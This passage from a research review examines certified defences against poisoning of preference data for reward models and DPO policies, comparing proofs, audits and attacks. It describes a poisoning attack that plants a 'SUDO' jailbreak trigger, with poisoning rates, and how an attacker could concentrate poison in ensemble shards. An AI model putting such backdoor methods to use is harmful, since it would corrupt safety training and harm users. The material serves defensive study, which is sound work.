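SignCert-PO performed best in five of the six settings and took about as long per step as ordinary training. Its large gain with Pythia 1B depends partly on when training stops. Ordinary training peaked at 55.8% before falling to 21.0%, while SignCert-PO peaked at 62.1%. Finding the peak requires a reliable judge, which a developer may not have, but Ono and colleagues also used their judge to tune every method. A simpler version that weights responses only by the size of their advantage reached 54.3%, so most of the improvement doesn't depend on the feature distances in the radius. With the weakest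 KL penalty tested, SignCert-PO did not prevent the policy from collapsing.

### From changed weights to poisoned data

SignCert-PO certifies against changes to the reward model's parameters, not against poisoned data. Ono and colleagues did not poison any preferences, and their method does not relate c to a number of flipped labels. A shift bound for linear reward models could supply that relation, but this is an inference that no one appears to have tested.

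In the example with 86,000 pairs, the clean weights lie within k/86 of the trained weights if the attacker flipped at most k labels, so a sign is safe if k/86 is smaller than Δⱼ. The response with radius 0.71 would keep its sign under any 61 flips, and the one with radius 0.125 under any ten. To guard against 20 flips, the developer would set c to 20/86, or about 0.23. The second response's sign would then be uncertain, so a cautious developer would give it a weight of zero. SignCert-PO assigns it a negative weight, which would be hard to justify because an uncertain sign may still be correct.

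The two results fit together only if their assumptions match:

- The features must be the same in the clean and poisoned reward models. Ono and colleagues trained all the layers in their experiments. They prove that, to a first approximation, the smallest change to all the parameters that reverses a sign is never larger than the smallest change to the last layer alone. The last-layer radius may therefore overstate the protection. It did predict which signs would survive random changes to the whole model, with a rank correlation of 0.72, but an attacker's changes are not random.
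- Both results must measure distance in the same way. Ono and colleagues also give a version of the radius that counts a change as larger in directions where the preference data determine the weights well. This could make the combined certificate tighter, but it uses the curvature of the loss at the trained weights. The proof would need a lower limit on the curvature everywhere between the trained and clean weights.
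- The responses must be the same. Poisoning can change the size of an update without changing its sign, and after one such update the clean and poisoned policies write different responses. The combined certificate would therefore show that each update in the actual run goes in the direction the clean reward model would have chosen. It would not show that the final policy is close to the clean one.

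### Prompts with a hidden trigger

*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) simulated an annotator who adds the word "SUDO" to harmful prompts and marks the more harmful response as preferred. Poisoning 0.5% of the pairs (212) lowered the reward model's accuracy at recognising the safer response from 75% to 44% when the trigger was present. Without the trigger, accuracy stayed about the same even with 10% of the pairs poisoned.

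A certificate for the prompt without the trigger would not have revealed this attack. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) describes voting certificates as pointwise, meaning that each covers a single input, so the prompt with the trigger needs its own certificate. The developer can't check every possible trigger in advance. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 2.5 billion two-token endings for each prompt. Rando and Tramèr tried seven triggers, including a single dollar sign, and all worked about equally well.

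A bound on how far poisoning can move the weights of a linear reward model avoids this problem, because it covers every prompt whose features stay within the assumed range, with or without a trigger. A developer who relies on pointwise certificates could compute one for each prompt used in reinforcement learning and discard the prompts whose certified radii are small. This might remove many poisoned prompts, but it would not certify how the trained policy responds to a trigger that a user types later.

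Rando and Tramèr also found that the backdoor did not carry over easily from the reward model to the policy. For models with up to 13 billion parameters, the attacker had to poison around 5% of the data, ten times the share that damaged the reward model. They suggest that the attack is harder because the attacker does not control the responses generated during reinforcement learning. Poisoning 5% of the data also damaged the reward model more, leaving its accuracy near 30%, so the tenfold difference partly reflects the need for a stronger effect on the reward model. A smaller share was enough when training lasted longer or the attack was limited to a single topic.

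### Certifying the policy directly

Differential privacy avoids these difficulties but makes the reward model noisier. As in Cho and Sun's method, the guarantee carries over in full to a policy that uses the preference data only through a private reward model, whatever the value of β.

Voting among policies also avoids the step from rewards to probabilities. Ghitu and Wicker certify the tokens that an ensemble of DPO-trained policies produces, so their proof needs no bound on rewards and no assumption that training reached its optimum. The proof would also work for policies trained with reinforcement learning if each shard had its own reward model, policy and prompts. Rando and Tramèr assume that reinforcement learning reuses the prompts from the preference data, so if the shards shared those prompts, one poisoned record could affect every policy.

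Ghitu and Wicker describe triggered backdoors as an open challenge. Guaranteeing before release that no trigger works remains unsolved, but the developer can certify a prompt by vote when it arrives, without knowing whether it contains a trigger. The system can decline to answer if the radius is too small.

A vote certifies only the prompt in question, and the developer has to run every shard's policy for each answer. The bound for the linear reward model applies to every prompt and response within the assumed feature range and requires running only one policy, but it covers only five flips if no odds are allowed to more than double.

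## How far do certified bounds lie below observed robustness, and why?

Ghitu and Wicker certified their 20 DPO-trained models against at most nine changed preference pairs, close to the limit for 20 votes. In a separate test, they altered about 10% of the preference data, and an ensemble of the same kind resisted most of the attack, although no certificate covers that many changes. They don't state how many pairs they used, but if they used all 160,800 in Kusaka and colleagues' version of the same Anthropic data, the nine certified pairs are 0.006% of the data and the attack altered about 16,000, nearly 1,800 times as many.

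The table puts these figures beside other certificates and attacks.

| Kind | Source | Model and data | Pairs or examples | Share of data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | Ghitu and Wicker | 20 OLMo-1B models, Anthropic comparisons | 9 | 0.006% | First token cannot change on 46% of prompts |
| Proof | Levine and Feizi | 50 classifiers, CIFAR-10 images | 9 | 0.02% | Half of test images correct and certified |
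| Proof | Mohgaonkar and colleagues | 10 very wide networks, CIFAR-10 images | 219 flips | 0.4% | Half of the correct predictions cannot change |
| Proof | Ghitu and Wicker | 500 OLMo-2 models, tool requests | 249 | 0.5% | No other tool can win on half of requests |
| Proof | Rosenfeld and colleagues | Linear classifier, dog and fish images | 23 flips | 1.3% | 81% of test images correct and certified |
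| Successful attack | Wu and colleagues | LLaMA-7B reward model, safety comparisons | 258 flips per 86,000 | 0.3% | Attacker's chosen responses almost always promoted |
| Successful attack | Rando and Tramèr | Reward model, harmful prompts | 212 | 0.5% | Accuracy with the trigger falls from 75% to 44% |
| Successful attack | Baumgärtner and colleagues | FLAN-T5 XL reward model, Anthropic comparisons | 2,000 | 4.6% | At least 65% of targeted rankings reversed |
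| Mostly failed attack | Ghitu and Wicker | 20 OLMo-1B models, Anthropic comparisons | about 16,000 | 10% | Mentions of Tesla rise by 6 points, against 49 in a single model |

Only the first of these proofs concerns preference data. Rando and Tramèr's attack used more than 20 times as many pairs as that proof covers, but it targeted a different model and had a different goal, so the true threshold for the ensemble need not lie between the two numbers.

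### What a failed attack leaves open

A successful attack sets an upper limit on the poison a model can withstand, but a failed attack sets no limit. The test with 16,000 altered pairs therefore doesn't show that the ensemble would withstand 16,000 pairs, or even 100, from a better attacker. Ghitu and Wicker took their attack from *PoisonBench* and report no version adapted to the ensemble. An attacker who knew how the hash function assigns pairs to shards could have concentrated the same amount of poison in 11 of the 20 shards, raising the poisoned share of their data from 10% to about 18%.

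When a poisoning attack does little damage in an experiment, the attack may be weak or the model may be robust. In *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tried to tell these explanations apart for linear classifiers. They added 3% poisoned data using four of the strongest known attacks. The error rate rose by less than 4 percentage points on two tasks with handwritten digits, by about 9 points on telling dogs from fish, and by over 30 points on the Enron emails. The attacks mostly did about equally well on any one dataset, which suggests that the differences between datasets come from the data.

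To check this, Suya and colleagues worked out the best possible attack on two classes with bell-shaped distributions. They proved that even this attack does little damage if the classes lie far apart and vary little, and the attacker can insert only a narrow range of points. These properties largely explained the results on the real datasets too.

By the same reasoning, preference data should be fairly easy to poison. Honest annotators often disagree, so the two classes overlap, and an attacker can insert almost any text. But Suya and colleagues didn't test preference data, and their attacker wants to raise the overall error rate rather than change the answers on one topic.

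### Can one pair really capture a shard?

The voting certificate treats a shard's model as controlled by the attacker once any one of its pairs has changed. For Ghitu and Wicker's ensemble this is probably very pessimistic. Each shard would hold about 8,000 pairs, and each OLMo model trained for 250 steps on batches of 80, so any given pair would account for only two or three of the 20,000 examples used in training. In the 10% attack, each shard probably contained around 800 poisoned pairs, yet the ensemble rarely mentioned the target. The proof still has to allow for a model so evenly split between two opening words that a single pair might change its choice.

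For attackers who can only flip labels, Mohgaonkar and colleagues dropped the assumption that one flip is enough to change a model's vote. This raised the certified budget for ten shards of images from at most five flips to a median of 219. The advantage shrank as they added shards and eventually disappeared, because one flip can change the vote of a model trained on very few examples. The assumption therefore lowers the certified bound most when shards are large, as in the preference ensemble. But inserted text may do more damage than a flipped label, so dropping the assumption may not help as much against attackers who can insert text.

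For these image models, looseness in the proof explains almost none of the remaining gap. Mohgaonkar and colleagues also computed upper limits on each ensemble's true radius, and these mostly matched the certified radii. Where the two match, an attack that needs many more flips than the certified radius is much weaker than the best possible attack.

Other proofs give much looser bounds. One bound for a log-linear DPO policy was about 2,000 times the measured divergence. Mohgaonkar and colleagues report that interval bounds on the weights become vacuous within a few training iterations, especially with many classes.

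A certified bound against an attacker who adapts can in principle be exact. The bound in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* equals the damage from the best possible attack if certain conditions hold and the developer finds the best function λ to account for future damage. The researchers suggest that AI systems might help find λ, since other researchers have already used them to find Lyapunov functions, which prove that a physical system is stable.

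A direct test for the preference ensemble would be to retrain one shard's model with 1, 10 and 100 poisoned pairs and see when its vote changes. Each attempt would take a twentieth of the compute used to train the ensemble. If a single pair often changed the vote, the certificate would be close to the ensemble's actual robustness. If changing a vote typically took about 50 pairs, even with the best attacks available, changing ten votes would take about 500, and the certificate would probably be too low by a factor of around 50. Ghitu and Wicker report no such test.

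### Changed answers and harmful answers

Part of the gap arises because the certificate and the attack test concern different outcomes. The certificate for nine pairs guarantees that the first token stays the same. The attack test counted mentions of a company or topic, and an ensemble can pass it even if many of its answers change. When Tesla was the target, the frequency of mentions in answers to prompts without the trigger also changed by 6.4 percentage points, so the poison affected ordinary answers. Ghitu and Wicker didn't count how many first tokens it changed.

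In their own certificates for Gemma2 with five changed pairs, ruling out only one harmful first token, rather than any change, raises the certified share of prompts from 45% to nearly 99%. This improves coverage at small budgets but hardly raises the largest possible budget, because any attacker who controls 11 of 20 votes can choose the output. The stricter outcome therefore explains very little of the gap between nine and 16,000 pairs.

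### How much would more shards help?

To certify a budget of 1% of 160,800 pairs, a developer would need at least 3,217 shards of 50 pairs each, and every model would have to vote the same way. If only 70% of the models chose the winning response, the developer would need about 8,000 shards of 20 pairs. The experiment with 500 tool-calling models showed that a model can learn some tasks from only 100 examples, but 20 comparisons provide little information about what people prefer across all topics.

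*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* proposes that a similar limit applies to every defence. Suppose the most data-efficient learner needs n clean examples to predict an input's label correctly with some fixed probability. According to the conjecture, an attacker can then reduce any learner trained on N examples to guessing on that input by inserting or removing about N/n examples. At that rate, a random sample of n examples contains about one poisoned example.

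The proof covers two idealised tasks. In the first, perfect features sort the inputs into k groups, and the learner only has to find each group's label. It needs about k examples before the relevant group is likely to appear, and an attacker can hide that group's label by changing about 1/k of the data. In the second, m inputs have nothing in common, so the learner has to memorise each label. It needs about m examples, and the attacker has to change about 1/m of the data.

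For classes with bell-shaped distributions, the lemmas prove less than the conjecture requires. They give a lower bound on n and show that the attacker needs at most N divided by that bound poisoned examples. If n is much larger than the bound, N/n poisoned examples may not be enough.

Noisy labels create this situation. If people prefer A to B 60% of the time, a learner needs about 40 comparisons to identify the favourite with 90% probability. With 100 comparisons, N/n is 2.5, but an attacker needs ten flips to produce a tie. If people prefer A 51% of the time, the learner needs about 4,100 comparisons. With 10,000 comparisons, N/n is 2.4, but the attacker needs 100 flips. The ratio of flips to N/n keeps growing as opinion becomes more evenly divided, so no fixed constant can make the conjecture's limit hold in this case. A vote among 10,000 "models", each trained on one comparison, would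 withstand 99 flips.

Where annotators honestly disagree, the conjecture may underestimate how much poison a defence can tolerate. Suya and colleagues argue that it can also overstate the power of an attacker who only inserts data and only wants to raise the overall error rate, and they point out that n is usually unknown.

The conjecture still suggests a practical way to increase certified budgets by using models that learn from less data. In the paper that proposed it, image classifiers were trained on automatically altered copies of their training images. On CIFAR-10, they reached the same accuracy with half as many images per shard, which allowed twice as many shards and roughly doubled the certified budget. On photographs of traffic signs, the certified budget more than tripled. A developer of reward models could similarly start from a model that already judges responses well, but the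 certificate would then depend on that starting model being free of poison.

### Finding the comparisons that matter most

A developer can also find an upper bound on the threshold without designing an attack, by searching for a few comparisons whose removal would reverse a conclusion. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, did this for leaderboards that rank language models by users' votes. These leaderboards use the Bradley-Terry model, as reward models do, but fit one score per language model instead of one per response.

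The audit estimates how the difference between two models' scores would change if a comparison's weight fell from 1 to 0. The estimate uses only the slope, which is the comparison's gradient divided by the curvature of the loss. The audit then removes the comparisons that contribute most to the current order, refits the scores and checks whether the order has changed.

In the 60–40 example, removing one win for A lowers the difference by about 0.4/24 = 0.017. The difference is 0.41, so the estimate for a reversal is 25 removals. In fact 21 are enough, because each removal makes the next one more effective. The developer would discover this by refitting without those 21 wins.

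In historical data from Chatbot Arena, removing 2 of 57,477 human votes changed the top-ranked model from one version of GPT-4 to another. In both votes, the version originally in second place had lost to a much weaker model, ranked 43rd or 45th. Such a loss is very unlikely under the Bradley-Terry model, so each one has almost the largest effect a single vote can have. A flipped label on a clear-cut pair has so much influence during DPO because of the same weighting.

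MT-bench, which uses 80 carefully designed questions and expert annotators, was much less sensitive. Changing its top model required removing 92 of 3,355 votes (2.7%). Votes cast by language models were not consistently more or less fragile than human votes.

These results also limit what anyone could certify. If removing two votes changes the leader, an attacker could have inserted those two votes and changed the result, so no valid certificate can protect the leader against two insertions. This may not matter on a leaderboard where two models are closely matched, since either could reasonably come first. Huang and colleagues did not audit a reward model, where a small change in scores can have a larger effect on the trained policy.

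The ranking may still be fragile when the audit finds nothing. Every reversal the audit reports is real, because Huang and colleagues refit the scores, but the search can miss a damaging set. *Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2024) constructs an example from a dataset in which removing any 158 data points cannot reverse the sign of a coefficient. After a slight change to the dataset, removing very few points reverses the sign, but the usual searches miss this small set and find only much larger ones.

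### Proofs and searches on the same data

Proving that no small damaging set exists is much harder. *Towards Practical Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression* (Freund and Hopkins, 2023) found this computationally difficult for regressions with three or more variables. A year later, Rubinstein and Hopkins made it practical for hundreds of variables. Their method adds up the largest estimated effects, as the audit does, and then bounds the error in that estimate, which arises because removing some data points changes how much the others affect the result. A second version handles categorical variables, where removing every member of a small group would leave that group's effect undetermined.

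The method was tested on 14 regressions from well-known economics studies. For four of them, the table shows how many removals are needed to reverse the sign of the main result.

| Study | Data points | Proven to need at least | Known to be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of growth figures in democracies and dictatorships | 3,895 | 29 | 110 |
| Cash transfers, narrowest gap | 4,543 | 5 | 5 |
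| Cash transfers, widest gap | 10,368 | 178 | 555 |
| Oregon health insurance, mental health | 21,601 | 31 | 118 |

In all 14 cases, the certified bound and the observed robustness differ by a factor of less than four. Both apply to the same model and conclusion, so the true threshold must lie between them. Nobody has such a pair for a language model trained on preferences.

The method could in principle certify a reward model that consists of a frozen language model and a last layer fitted by least squares, though no one appears to have tried this. Rubinstein and Hopkins can already certify a prediction for a new input, and the difference between two responses' features could serve as that input. Because the proof covers every possible set of removals, it would protect a ranking against inserted pairs, whatever text they contain. The main obstacle is memory, which grows with the square of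 the dataset's size. If memory use grows at that rate from their largest tests, 86,000 pairs would need roughly 700 gigabytes.

### Is a budget of nine pairs worth the cost?

Ghitu and Wicker consider their certificates useful for security despite being conservative. An attacker can't get around a proof by inventing a new method, and each answer has its own radius. They propose highlighting the parts of an answer with a low radius so that a person can check them before an AI agent acts, for example by transferring money. The adaptive certificates can also guide the choice of training settings, even where the bound is loose.

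The case against splitting the data among 20 models is that every attack in the table used more than nine pairs, so a developer who runs all 20 for every answer has not ruled out any of those attacks. Each model also learns from only a twentieth of the data. Mohgaonkar and colleagues question whether splitting is worthwhile, since a single model often did better against label flips. Spending the same money on vetting annotators might prevent more poisoning.

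On present evidence, the sceptics are right about certificates that count individual pairs, but a certificate that counts people could be much more useful. If each of the 20 or so most prolific crowdworkers in the data of Bai and colleagues had a separate shard and contributed equally, a radius of nine would cover nine corrupt workers and 36% of the data, rather than nine pairs and 0.006%. But 19 of the 20 models would have to give the same answer, even though each would be trained mainly on a different person's data and honest annotators often disagree.
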